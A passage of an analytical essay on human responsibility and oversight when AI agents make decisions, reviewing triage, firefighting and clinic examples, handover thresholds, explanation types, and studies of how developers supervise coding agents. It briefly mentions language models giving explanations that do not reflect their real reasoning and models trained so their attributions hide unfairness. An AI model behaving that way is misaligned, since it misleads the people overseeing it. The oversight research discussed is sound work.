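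The two experiments also tested different versions of dynamic task allocation. The agent proposed to the professionals how to divide the work, but the lay participants divided it themselves. The published results don't show whether this difference affected how responsible people felt, because they include no separate responsibility rating from the lay participants to compare with the professionals' 4.16.

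The different versions may also explain why the two groups experienced the workload differently. The professionals struggled to keep an overview when they shared the patients, but the lay participants generally reported a fairly good overview and little time pressure. Perhaps people can keep track of an agent's patients more easily when they have chosen those patients themselves. The professionals may also have been more aware of the information they lacked.

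A more direct test would use an agent that makes every decision and let only half of the participants overrule it. If those participants felt more responsible than the rest even when they never overruled the agent, having the power to do so would be enough to make a difference. If they felt more responsible only after overruling it, the designer would have to find ways to keep people actively involved. The first result is plausible because the professionals wanted to be able to overrule the agent, but they could want that power without feeling responsible for how they use it.

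Varying whether the agent shares the person's priorities would also help. Neither triage experiment did this, so neither can show whether people feel more responsible for an agent that decides as they would. Langford reports in *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* that British and American scientists took a step in this direction in October 2025. They first assessed how military participants set priorities among casualties, then had them review triage decisions by a "lead medic" that either matched or departed from those priorities. Participants learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI. The scientists had asked whether participants would trust the medic enough to delegate decisions to it, and were still analysing the results when Langford wrote. Someone might delegate because she is willing to answer for the medic's decisions or because she would rather not, so willingness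 to delegate may not show whether she feels responsible.

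## Setting the point at which the agent hands a decision to the human

In the triage simulation, the agent passed a decision to the human when two patients had equal or similar scores. That rule only works when people compete for the same thing, such as a bed. It does not apply when a robot finds an injured person in a burning building and somebody has to decide whether to risk firefighters' lives to rescue them. Verhagen and colleagues developed a more general rule with the fire brigade in Rotterdam, which already uses a remote-controlled robot in fires that are too dangerous for people. Their agent predicts how morally sensitive each decision is, and hands the decision to the human if the predicted sensitivity exceeds a threshold.

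Researchers used a simulated fire to test two thresholds at which the agent would hand a decision to the human. The choice mattered a great deal, because people took back only about a quarter of the sensitive decisions that the agent had kept.

### Predicting moral sensitivity

The firefighters first named the four facts they considered most important for each of four decisions. How long the fire had been burning was always one of them, but it did not significantly predict how sensitive people thought a decision was, so the researchers dropped it, leaving three facts per decision.

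| Decision | Facts that predict its sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Keep searching for victims, or switch to fighting the fire | Number of victims, minutes until the building collapses, whether anyone has found the source of the fire |
| Put out the fire in an office first, or first evacuate the mildly injured people in it | Number of victims, speed of the smoke, whether anyone has found the source |
| Send in firefighters to find the source | Number of victims, minutes until collapse, temperature |
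| Send in firefighters to rescue a critically injured victim | Minutes until collapse, temperature, distance between the victim and the source |

Next, 54 people read descriptions of these decisions and rated each from 0 (not morally sensitive) to 6 (extremely morally sensitive). They also explained how the facts would have to change for them to give a very different rating, and said how comfortable they would be if the robot made the decision. The researchers then fitted a linear regression for each type of decision, which finds the weights that make a sum of the facts match the ratings as closely as possible. For the rescue decision, the result was:

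M = 6.47 − 0.050R − 1.91T − 0.48D

M is the predicted moral sensitivity and R is the number of minutes until the building collapses. T is 1 if the temperature is below a safety threshold and 0 if it is above. D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 if the victim is far away. In a hot building with a distant source, T and D are both 0, so only the time matters:

M = 6.47 − 0.050R

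The score rises by half a point every ten minutes. It is 3.47 (6.47 − 3.00) with 60 minutes left, 4.47 with 40 minutes left, and 5.47 with 20 minutes left.

### From a score to a threshold

The comfort ratings ran from −3 (extremely uncomfortable) to +3 (extremely comfortable), and another regression showed that comfort with the robot deciding turned negative at a sensitivity of 4.2. Verhagen and colleagues treated 4.2 as the appropriate threshold, but they wanted to compare two levels of autonomy, so they gave the more autonomous agent a threshold of 5.0 and the less autonomous one 3.5. Each agent kept a decision unless the decision's sensitivity score exceeded the agent's threshold.

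| Minutes until collapse | Score | Who decides at 3.5 | Who decides at 4.2 | Who decides at 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3.47 | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| 40 | 4.47 | Human | Human | Agent |
| 20 | 5.47 | Human | Human | Human |

The less autonomous agent therefore starts handing over this decision with about 59 minutes remaining, and the more autonomous one with about 29. During the half hour between, the handover threshold alone determines whether a person or the agent decides to send firefighters in. If the temperature is below the safety threshold, the score cannot exceed 4.56, so the more autonomous agent makes every such rescue decision itself.

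At 4.2, the *average* rater was neither comfortable nor uncomfortable, so some raters may well have objected to the robot making much less sensitive decisions. The figure also measures what people would accept, which might not be what they ought to accept. Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge that no objectively correct threshold exists. Still, asking people where they become uncomfortable is better than letting a programmer pick a number, and a hospital or a bank could set its threshold this way too.

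### Checking the formulas before relying on them

An agent can hand over the wrong decisions even if its formula fits the ratings. With 60 minutes left, the rescue decision falls 0.03 points short of the lower threshold, so the agent would keep it, then hand it over less than a minute later. The raters used whole numbers, so a difference of 0.03 is meaningless. It would be safer to hand over any decision within, say, a quarter of a point of the threshold.

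The weight given to time is also less certain than it looks. In the rescue decision, the survey always put the collapse 30 minutes away, so the raters' direct scores cannot show how time affected sensitivity. The weight presumably comes from their answers about how the facts would have to change. With only two versions of each decision, the 54 raters can have given at most 432 direct scores, but the regressions used 1,153 data points. Much of the model therefore seems to depend on what raters imagined they would say about situations the survey did not describe.

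Some of the weights are odd. For example, a fire close to the victim lowers the sensitivity score by 0.48, although it presumably makes the rescue more dangerous. Sensitivity is not the same as danger, and perhaps raters thought a nearby fire left less of a choice. But a designer should ask firefighters whether such a result makes sense before building it into an agent.

Missing information causes a more serious problem. The formula for sending firefighters to find the source is:

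M = 3.58 + (victims) − 0.020R + (temperature)

The term for victims is 3.26 if the team knows there are several and 2.27 if the number is unclear. The term for temperature is 0 when it is close to the safety threshold. With 120 minutes left and the temperature close to the threshold, the score is 4.44 if there are several victims and 3.45 if the number is unclear. The less autonomous agent would hand over the decision when there are several victims but keep it when the number is unclear. It would therefore decide by itself whether to send people into a fire without knowing whether there was anyone to save.

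The formula for switching tactics behaves similarly. If the team knows of at least one victim, the score stays above 5.0 throughout the task and both agents hand the decision over. If the number of victims is unknown, the score never exceeds 4.80 and the more autonomous agent always keeps the decision. The lower score is reasonable as an average of people's ratings, since the building might be empty, but using it to decide handovers is questionable because missing information is often a good reason to ask a person. A designer could add a separate rule that hands over any decision for which an important fact is missing.

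These calculations need only the formulas, so a designer can do them before building anything. The lowest and highest possible scores are worth working out for each type of decision. If both fall on the same side of the threshold, the designer has in effect assigned that type permanently to the human or the agent, and should make that choice deliberately.

### The firefighting experiment

The 72 participants came from the researchers' university and personal contacts, and most were between 25 and 34. Each supervised two simulated robots, one with each threshold, in separate 14-room office buildings. The robots searched for victims and put out fires, and sent messages when a decision came up. Each task lasted up to 15 minutes. Participants could take over any decision the agent had assigned to itself, or give the agent one it had assigned to them.

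The researchers varied the order of the agents and of the buildings. Each participant received one of three kinds of message, the same kind with both agents. All three kinds included the situation, the options, who would decide and the predicted sensitivity.

- The basic message contained nothing else.
- The second kind added a feature attribution, a chart of how much each fact had raised or lowered the predicted sensitivity.
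- The third kind added a consequence explanation for both options.

The experiment tested consequence explanations under favourable conditions, because the researchers wrote them by hand beforehand and knew what could happen in the game. For instance, if participants put out a fire before evacuating people, iron sometimes fell from the roof and blocked the exit. In a real fire, an agent would have to predict such dangers, and its predictions might be wrong.

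Mistakes also had minor consequences in the game. Simulated firefighters turned back if a participant sent them somewhere too dangerous, and most participants rescued every victim. Neither the threshold nor the kind of message significantly affected how many victims they rescued, so the experiment shows how people behaved and what they thought of the agents, but not which threshold leads to better decisions.

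### What the threshold changed

The less autonomous agent handed people 70.62% of the decisions and the more autonomous one 18.58%, but only 52.78% of participants said afterwards that they had noticed a difference between the two. This is perhaps understandable, since the agents otherwise behaved alike and the participants were busy with a fire. But a supervisor who cannot tell whether she is making seven decisions in ten or two in ten does not know how much she has left to the agent, and it is hard for her to feel responsible for decisions she has not noticed. A running count of who has made which decisions would be a simple remedy.

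| Measure | Less autonomous agent | More autonomous agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the agent's morality (0 to 7) | 5.81 | 5.44 | Significant |
| Trust in the agent's ability (0 to 7) | 5.92 | 5.65 | Not significant |
| Stated agreement with who decided what | Higher | Lower | Significant |
| Share of the agent's assignments that people left unchanged | Higher | Lower | Significant |
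| Overall control score (0 to 100%) | 50.58% | 46.90% | Significant |

Participants rated the agents' morality with words such as "ethical", "sincere" and "principled". These ratings showed slightly more moral trust in the less autonomous agent, though both agents followed the same firefighting guidelines. The control score, which equals a person's weakest result on several measures, was less than four points higher with the less autonomous agent. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, which penalised people for failing to take back sensitive decisions. People had little chance to make that mistake with the less autonomous agent, because it had already handed those decisions over.

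Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer being more involved to having a more autonomous agent. The results for trust and agreement support this, but the direct evidence about preferences is weaker. Of the 38 participants who noticed a difference between the agents, 22 would choose the less autonomous one in real life, 11 would choose the more autonomous one, and five had no preference. The other 34 noticed no difference, so they had little basis for preferring one threshold to another.

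The more autonomous agent kept the decisions scored between 4.2 and 5.0, although the average rater would have been uncomfortable letting the robot make them. Participants could take these decisions back, but on average they did so for only 26.99% of them. This share varied widely between participants (standard deviation 29.70 percentage points), so some must have taken back few or none and others a large share.

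Verhagen and colleagues think this shows that people struggled to act on their responsibility, but it might also mean that participants disagreed with the threshold of 4.2. In interviews, those who had left decisions alone mostly said that they trusted the agent and found it competent, predictable and ethical. This was a fair description, since the agent followed the guidelines. *Explainable AI for human supervision over firefighting robots*, a student project by Negrila that Verhagen supervised, also reports high trust and little disagreement.

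Letting people take decisions back from the agent is a poor substitute for having the agent hand them over. If a hospital wants a doctor to make a certain kind of decision, it should set the threshold so that the agent gives it to her, rather than rely on her to notice that the agent has kept it.

### How low should the threshold be?

A lower threshold prevents the agent from keeping sensitive decisions, but it also makes the agent hand over more decisions that nobody would mind it making. In earlier work for *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (2024), the researchers discussed these two kinds of error with five experts, two of whom argued that missed interventions matter much more for human control than needless ones. A supervisor who steps in needlessly is at least paying attention and keeping responsibility for the outcome, while one who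 does nothing when the robot has misjudged the situation is not in control in any useful sense.

This favours a low threshold, but only up to a point. All five experts also thought that a supervisor missing something because she is overloaded indicates a lack of meaningful control. A designer who lowers the threshold to catch every sensitive decision might cause that overload.

The threshold determines what share of the decisions the human has to make, so its effect on her workload is easy to estimate. The published statistics imply about 13 decisions per task. The less autonomous agent would hand over about nine of them in 15 minutes, and the more autonomous one two or three. Suppose a supervisor needs 90 seconds to make a decision and 20 seconds to check one of the agent's. With the less autonomous agent she would have about 15 minutes of work, which leaves no time for anything unexpected.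 With the more autonomous one she would have about seven. (The times are invented, and a fire officer would have to measure her own.)

Participants' answers to a questionnaire on experienced control are consistent with this. It asked about keeping an overview and coping with time pressure, among other things. The questionnaire score was the lowest of the component scores in 26.03% of cases with the less autonomous agent, but in only 12.16% with the more autonomous one. Verhagen and colleagues recommend involving people more, but suspect that people would not want to make nearly all the decisions.

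A reasonable approach is to set the threshold at or somewhat below the point where people become uncomfortable with the agent deciding, and then calculate the workload. If the workload is too high, the designer should first look for more staff or a quicker way to present each decision, because raising the threshold to reduce the workload would leave the agent with decisions that people don't want it to make.

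### What consequence explanations changed

People overrode the agent's division of decisions more often when the messages included consequences than when they included a feature attribution or no extra information (both differences were significant at the 5% level). The researchers also sorted every decision by whether the participant left it where it was, took it back or gave it to the agent. Participants who saw the consequences took back more decisions than would be expected if the message made no difference, and those who saw no extra information took back fewer.

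The association was small, with a Cramér's V of 0.086 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The p-value was below 0.0001, but the test treated about 1,900 decisions by 72 people as independent. One person's decisions tend to resemble each other, so the p-value overstates the evidence. The comparison of each participant's overall rate of agreement avoids this problem and is better evidence that the effect is real.

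The explanations seemed to matter most for sensitive decisions, where people most needed them. With the more autonomous agent, people who saw the consequences took back a growing share of decisions as sensitivity rose above 4.1, while the share stayed flat for the other two groups. If this holds up, consequence explanations help people pick out the decisions they ought to make, rather than just making them interfere more. But the researchers drew this conclusion from a graph, not a statistical test, and each point on the graph represents only about 25 decisions on average, so a single decision could move a point by four percentage points.

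The kind of message had no significant effect on trust, stated agreement or the overall control score. Consequence explanations are therefore likely to change how some people handle some decisions, but unlikely to make up for a threshold that is too high.

### Did people take on greater moral responsibility?

Verhagen and colleagues write that people "take on greater moral responsibility" when agents explain potential consequences. Their experiment showed that people took over more decisions, but the published results don't show that people *felt* more responsible.

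People may take a decision back from the agent because they think it will get it wrong, because they enjoy the game more when they have something to do, or for many other reasons. The researchers interviewed 22 of the participants about their reasons. Responsibility or human control came up five times among those who had seen consequences, four times among those who had seen a feature attribution, and never among those with the basic message. This suggests that an explanation of either kind may prompt people to think about responsibility, but the difference between five and four is not evidence that consequences do so better. One participant who had seen the consequences said that "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions", but this reason is based on the sensitivity score, which every participant had seen.

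After each task, the researchers also asked participants directly to rate, from 1 to 7, how morally responsible they held themselves for bad outcomes, such as losing victims or putting firefighters at risk. Participants then rated how responsible they held the agent. The researchers averaged the two ratings and called the result the person's understanding of moral responsibility.

This average makes sense only if they first reversed the answer about the agent, so that blaming the agent lowered the score. The paper's appendix lists both questions but does not mention reversing either answer. Nor does the appendix to *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026), the dissertation that reprints the study. The table shows how much the reversal matters.

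| Own responsibility | Agent's responsibility | Average as described | Average with the agent's answer reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 |

Without the reversal, someone who takes all the responsibility gets the same score as someone who puts it all on the agent. The reversal gives these two people different scores, but it gives a middling 4 to someone who feels fully responsible and thinks the agent is too. The answer about oneself alone would have been a better measure than either average.

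The paper does not compare even the averaged score between the three kinds of message. It only includes that score in the overall control score, on which the messages made no significant difference. A second direct question asked whether participants felt responsible for the well-being of victims and firefighters, but the paper combines the answers with the rest of the questionnaire on experienced control and does not report them separately. Because most participants rescued everybody, many were also rating their responsibility for losses that had not occurred.

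The dissertation is more careful in places. It repeats the claim about moral responsibility as something the findings "suggest", but when Verhagen lists the study's contributions, he says only that people disagreed with the agent and took back decisions more often.

Behaviour and other indirect signs of responsibility can also differ from what people say about it. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025) reports that people's implicit sense of agency rose in morally challenging situations, while their stated responsibility fell when they interacted with an AI. These results come from different comparisons, so they don't contradict each other, but they are a reason not to use one measure as a substitute for the other.

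Verhagen and colleagues could test their claim with their existing data by comparing participants' answers about their own responsibility across the three kinds of message. The claim is plausible for decisions that people took back from the agent, since the health professionals in the triage simulation felt responsible for their own decisions, though not for the agent's. The firefighting experiment does not show that a consequence explanation makes people feel responsible for the decisions they leave with the agent.

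## Keeping a supervisor responsible when the agent decides alone

The agent in the firefighting experiment could hand sensitive decisions to a person. Other agents are too fast or too far away to do that, or make too many decisions for anyone to approve each one. A software agent, for example, may take hundreds of small steps while its user is in a meeting. A supervisor can still influence such agents, but mostly before they start and after they finish.

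### Control before, during and after the task

| When | What the supervisor can do | What limits her |
|---|---|---|
| Before | State priorities, set limits, agree on a plan | She has to foresee what the agent will encounter |
| During | Pause the agent, redirect it, overrule a decision | She has to notice the problem in time and be able to reach the agent |
| After | Review the results, reverse them, change the instructions | Some results are irreversible |

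A missile defence crew has to rely mainly on the limits it sets beforehand, while the operator of a remote robot can intervene whenever the connection works. A user can stop a long-running software agent at any time if she is watching it, but people use such agents largely so that they don't have to watch.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them from one company. The developers set limits in advance, drew up plans with the agent and reviewed the finished code, but they rarely watched the agent work. Most had given their agents small, quick tasks, so people may supervise longer tasks differently. Some developers found that they couldn't reliably correct an agent partway through, and one had to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again.

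A pause is more useful if the supervisor can keep the work that went well. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes VibeTrace, a tool that draws an agent's steps as a diagram, marks errors in red and lets the user start a new branch of the work. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, trial runs and deletions that people can undo. These options give a supervisor who missed a mistake more time to correct it. Perhaps few actions need approval beforehand. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a language model classified nearly a million agent actions and judged that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

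### Why instructing an agent may not feel like control

Designers can use value elicitation to let a supervisor influence every decision the agent makes. The triage simulation did this with a questionnaire about moral priorities, but the health professionals who answered it did not feel in control. A doctor who fills in a questionnaire at eight may not see its effects until nine. She can't easily tell whether her answers affected a decision, because the agent's decisions also depend on symptoms and free beds. If she dislikes a decision, she can change her answers only for the next shift.

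Even a very short delay may weaken the immediate feeling of control. Didion and colleagues found that people lacked this feeling for the final outcome of an instruction, even when the outcome came almost at once. In their second experiment, 50 people pressed a key and a computer voice said "left" or "right". A game character then moved that way to win or lose points, at most 1.3 seconds after the key press.

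When participants picked the direction themselves, they mostly judged afterwards that they had caused the movement, so a designer should ask for specific instructions. But when they could pick, they chose to win points more than 99% of the time, so the experiment can't show whether people also accept responsibility when a specific instruction turns out badly.

### Do explanations help when the effects come late?

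Van der Waa and colleagues suggested that an agent should explain the consequences of people's instructions when the effects are delayed. In a master's thesis at TU Delft, *Using explanations to improve subjective experience of control*, Zhang (2022) tested this with 34 people in a simulated rescue. Participants ranked five characteristics of victims, such as age, vital signs and distance, and chose which kind of victim to favour on each. A robot then rescued victims in that order of priority over three rounds, while participants could only watch.

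Half of the participants saw explanations on the screen as the robot worked, and the other half saw none. In each explanation, participants read which victim the robot would rescue and which priority had decided the choice, then which victim it would have rescued if they had ranked the priorities differently. Zhang paused the task to ask participants what was happening and what would happen next, and afterwards they rated how much control they felt.

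| Measure | No explanations | Explanations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of what would happen next | 26.47% | 40.20% | 0.036 |
| Correct answers overall | 30.39% | 41.01% | 0.029 |
| Felt control (1 to 5) | 3.12 | 3.10 | 0.869 |

The explanations helped people predict the robot's behaviour but did not make them feel more in control. The improvement in prediction is less impressive because the explanations covered some of the material in the prediction questions. The result for felt control is uncertain because, with 17 people in each group, the data are compatible with a rise or fall of about 0.4 points.

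The control score was the average of the answers to five statements, one of which was "I feel responsible for the well-being of the victims". Zhang did not report the answers to that statement separately, so the thesis reports felt responsibility only as part of a broader score.

People who predicted the robot's behaviour better also tended to feel more in control, but better predictions may not have caused this. Frequent players of computer games felt more in control too, so being comfortable with the simulation might explain part of the pattern. Several participants missed information because of the pace, and six felt they had too little part in the task. One complained, "I could not override its choice of victim."

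Zhang's participants saw the explanations only after they had committed to their priorities, so the experiment did not test whether people feel more responsible if they see the consequences while they can still change the instruction.

### Previewing a rule on 16 past cases

A designer can provide such a preview by simulating what the agent would do. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar tool for policymakers. It uses language models to simulate a crowd, and lets users intervene as events unfold and compare the outcomes of different choices. Previewing an agent should be easier than simulating a crowd, because the hospital can run the agent itself on old records.

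Suppose a clinic has six appointments each morning, and an agent books them overnight when no doctor is on duty. The agent scores each patient's urgency from 0 to 100 and books the six with the highest scores. The supervising doctor worries that nobody will notice if a patient who lives alone gets worse, so she proposes adding 15 points to these patients' scores. Before the rule takes effect, the agent applies it to 16 patients from an earlier night. (All the numbers are invented.)

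Four patients are urgent enough to get an appointment with or without the rule, and eight never get one. The other four compete for the two remaining appointments.

| Patient | Lives alone | No rule | 15 extra points | 10 extra points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 70, booked | 70, waits | 70, booked |
| B | No | 66, booked | 66, waits | 66, waits |
| C | Yes | 63, waits | 78, booked | 73, booked |
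| D | Yes | 58, waits | 73, booked | 68, waits |

With 15 extra points, C and D would take the appointments of A and B. The doctor opens the records and finds that A had chest pain. She did not intend the rule to put D, who was 12 points less urgent, ahead of him, so she tries 10 points instead. Now only B and C swap. Their urgency differs by just three points, and she thinks living alone should decide between them. She approves the rule and records her reason.

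The next morning, the agent rescores the night's patients without the rule the doctor gave it, and shows her only those whose outcome the rule changed. One man lost his appointment because he is recorded as living with his wife, who has actually been in hospital for a week. The clinic keeps a seventh appointment free until ten o'clock for corrections, so the doctor gives it to him and updates his record.

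Sixteen cases are too few to reveal every problem. If a rule harms one patient in 50, a random sample of 16 will contain no such patient about 72% of the time. The clinic should add awkward cases and cases near the cut-off. If the agent uses a language model, it may decide the same case differently on another run, so the preview should run each case several times.

Didion and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that a preview would make the doctor feel more responsible, because she would give a specific instruction and see whom it affects. A direct test would compare supervisors who see the cases before approving a rule with supervisors who approve the same rule without seeing them.

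### What people do when they supervise software agents

Developers already supervise agents that can work alone for long periods. Anthropic analysed the use of its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that the median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026, but one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. New users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

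Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but people who no longer approve actions in advance also have more mistakes to interrupt, because they haven't already caught them at the approval stage. On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it. Such questions can alert a supervisor to decisions she would otherwise have missed, if the agent asks at the right moments.

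Approving every step can become a formality. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of individual permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. Most individual requests were probably harmless, so the 97% alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

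Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects. Still, the results are a reason to ask a supervisor to examine a plan closely rather than approve a hundred separate steps.

Surveys also suggest that people supervise agents selectively. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% of respondents reviewed changes step by step, and 42.1% sometimes skipped or cut short their reading of the agent's reasoning because they were short of time, tired or faced with too much information. In a survey of 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 57% watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, most often because the agent had misunderstood the task. Only 20% logged or audited its actions.

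Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action, such as running commands or opening sensitive files, without a close look. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions less carefully. Although 83% said agents reduced their workload, 63% found at least half of the listed supervision activities very or extremely demanding.

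Knowing about risks didn't seem to help either. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. This seems to conflict with Kupfer and colleagues' finding that people checked more when they knew a hiring dashboard could be wrong. But Wu and colleagues did not control which developers knew of a problem, and general awareness of incidents may be less useful than knowing what to check in a particular case.

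These studies of developers measured reliance, review and intervention, but not how responsible people felt. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) comes closer, because it asked people to compare tasks they felt were their own with tasks they did not. One respondent had deliberately let an AI make a game and said "I would not call the results mine". Another felt more ownership of a travel plan after a long exchange with the AI. A third felt the same ownership of both tasks. However, people who call a result their own may still be unwilling to answer for its faults.

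*The New Social Image* (2026) measured how accountable people rated themselves and their peers at work, defining accountability as a sense of duty and responsibility. Ratings were lower when people worked with a more competent AI, and lower still when a highly competent AI also took more initiative. The study did not examine the supervision of long-running agents, but it suggests that better agents could make it harder to keep supervisors feeling responsible.

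### Can involvement create a false sense of control?

More involvement could make a supervisor feel in control without giving her any more power. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for a related problem, from three studies of how people check a web-browsing agent's work, each with 12 participants. In the first, participants and the agent tried to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

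The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the third study, people found errors faster with this interface, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying that the agent's process was reasonable. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that the usual summaries of an agent's steps create "an illusion of accountability". The researchers measured verification and confidence, but not how responsible people felt. Each study had 12 people, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

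Zhang's participants understood the robot better but did not feel more in control of it, and some noticed that they could not overrule it. So information does not always give people a false sense of control, although it may make them too sure that the agent is right.

*Meaningful human control of drones* (Steen, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2022) treats information and control as separate conditions for an operator's responsibility. Information includes being able to foresee what may happen, and control includes the freedom to act on one's own judgement. A preview helps with information, but for control the doctor also needs to be able to reject the rule.

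A designer can check each step that involves the supervisor by asking what would happen if the supervisor objected. If the doctor rejects a rule during the preview, the agent does not use it. If she finds a mistake at nine o'clock, she can use the spare seventh appointment to correct it. But if the clinic gives that appointment away, asking her to sign the list of bookings may only put her in a moral crumple zone, where she takes the blame for mistakes she cannot correct. She can still answer for the rule she approved, but whoever gave away the appointment should answer for the patients she can no longer help.

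## Matching explanations to the human's role

A preview of past cases suits a doctor who sets an agent's rules, because she has to know what a rule will do before she approves it. It would be of little use to someone deciding about a single patient. At the bank, where an agent reads loan applications and recommends approval or refusal, three people need different explanations because they make different decisions. The loan officer decides whether to follow the recommendation. Her manager divides the work by deciding whether an application should go to an officer or stay with the agent. The head of credit supervises the agent by setting its rules, and decides whether they need changing.

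### How explanations work, and how they mislead

Suppose an applicant asks for a loan that would bring his total repayments to €900 a month. The agent finds one payslip for €2,400 a month, so repayments would take 37.5% of his income. It starts every applicant at 62 points, then subtracts 2 points for each percentage point above 30%. It also subtracts 4 because he has been in his job for less than a year, and adds 6 because he has never missed a payment:

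62 − 15 − 4 + 6 = 49

The cut-off is 55, so the agent recommends refusal. But the applicant also earns €600 a month from an evening job, and that payslip is a photograph that the agent could not read. On his real income of €3,000, repayments would take 30% and he would score 64. (All the numbers are invented.)

In a confidence explanation, the agent might report that it was right in 172 of 200 similar past applications. Van der Waa and colleagues would prefer the agent to show some of those cases too, so that people can see why it is confident, but reviewing them takes time. Here the number would mislead the officer, because the agent has compared the applicant with people who live on €2,400 a month, and its record with them is a poor guide to its accuracy for him. The bank also seldom learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so for refusals "right" may only mean that an officer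 agreed.

A feature attribution is easy to produce for this formula, since the points show what each fact contributed. Many models are too complicated for contributions to be read off directly. A common method called LIME makes small changes to the application, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula that behaves like the model for similar applications. The officer sees the weights from this simple formula, which may approximate the model poorly.

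Attributions are quick to read, but van der Waa and colleagues list several problems with them. Some are unreliable. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that certain methods for highlighting the important parts of an image gave much the same picture after they randomised the model's parameters, so the pictures can't have depended much on what the model had learned. Attributions can also mislead when two facts usually go together. Young applicants have often not been in their jobs long, so a method may credit length of employment with an effect that comes from age. Developers can even train a model so that its attributions hide its unfairness. And an attribution doesn't show why a fact mattered, so people may interpret it differently.

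Even an accurate attribution could mislead the officer. She would correctly see that repayments counted most in the agent's calculation, and she might agree that 37.5% is a lot. She would be more likely to catch the mistake if the agent also showed the income figure it had used and the document that figure came from.

The triage simulation had a different problem. The ten lay people whose choices determined the agent's advice also rated how much each fact about a patient mattered to them, and the researchers wrote the attributions by hand from these ratings. The attributions therefore showed doctors what the raters considered important, not how the agent arrived at its advice.

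A contrastive explanation is short because it includes only what separates the agent's output from one alternative. If the alternative is approval, the explanation is that the applicant's income is too low, since about €2,610 a month would have brought him up to 55 points. But the officer may be wondering why the agent recommended refusal instead of asking for more documents. It did so because it treated the file as complete, and knowing that would lead her straight to the photograph. If the agent assumes that she means approval, its explanation will be correct but won't answer her question.

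In 2021, van der Waa and colleagues thought that in a complex moral task, an agent could not reliably infer from "Why this decision?" which alternative the person had in mind. They considered contrastive explanations practical when only two decisions are possible, the alternative is always the same, or the person has time to name it. An agent built on a current language model could ask the officer which alternative she means. But language models can write fluent explanations that do not reflect how they reached their output, so the content of the explanation should come from the scoring itself.

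A consequence explanation depends on a prediction, such as a simulation of the agent's behaviour under a new rule, and may omit effects that nobody has measured. If the agent warns that this applicant will probably fall behind on his repayments, it is relying on the same wrong income figure, but the officer may still find the warning more persuasive than "−15 points".

### Which explanation suits which role?

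Much of van der Waa and colleagues' reasoning about roles depends on whether the agent knows the right alternative. When a person makes each decision and is about to depart from the agent's advice, the agent knows the alternative, which is its own advice. A contrastive explanation can draw her attention to something she has overlooked. A confidence explanation helps her judge how far to trust the advice, and an attribution may reveal that the advice depends on something improper, such as a patient's marital status.

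A person who divides the work also chooses between two fixed options, since each case goes either to a human or to the agent. Van der Waa and colleagues therefore recommend a contrastive explanation of why a case does or doesn't need human judgement. They recommend an attribution explanation if the person wants to know what the agent intends to do with a case it is keeping, because there may be several alternatives.

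They recommend attributions for a supervisor who watches the agent make every decision, because attributions are quick to read and need little communication. This match seems the least convincing. An attribution might show the head of credit that the agent gives too much weight to short employment, but she also needs a consequence explanation to know what would happen if she changed the rule.

| Role | What researchers tried | What happened |
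|---|---|---|
| Decides each case | Confidence, attribution and contrastive explanations in simulated triage | The professionals barely used them |
| Divides the work | Explanations of the division and of the agent's intentions in triage; attributions or consequences in simulated firefighting | The professionals barely used them; people who saw consequences overrode the division more often |
| Supervises | Explanations of the agent's decisions in triage; the deciding priority and a contrast in Zhang's simulated rescue | The professionals learned more from watching; Zhang's participants predicted the robot better but felt no more in control |

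None of these studies gave people in one role the explanation recommended for another, so the matches remain proposals. The firefighting experiment came closest, because it compared two kinds of explanation within one role, but it didn't include a contrastive one. The triage interviews support explaining disagreements, because the professionals most often asked for an explanation when the agent's decision differed from their own first judgement.

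### Does the officer need the agent's reasons?

Disagreement is also central to *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, where Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue that a person often needs to know an AI system's reasons before others can properly hold her responsible for a decision she based on its advice.

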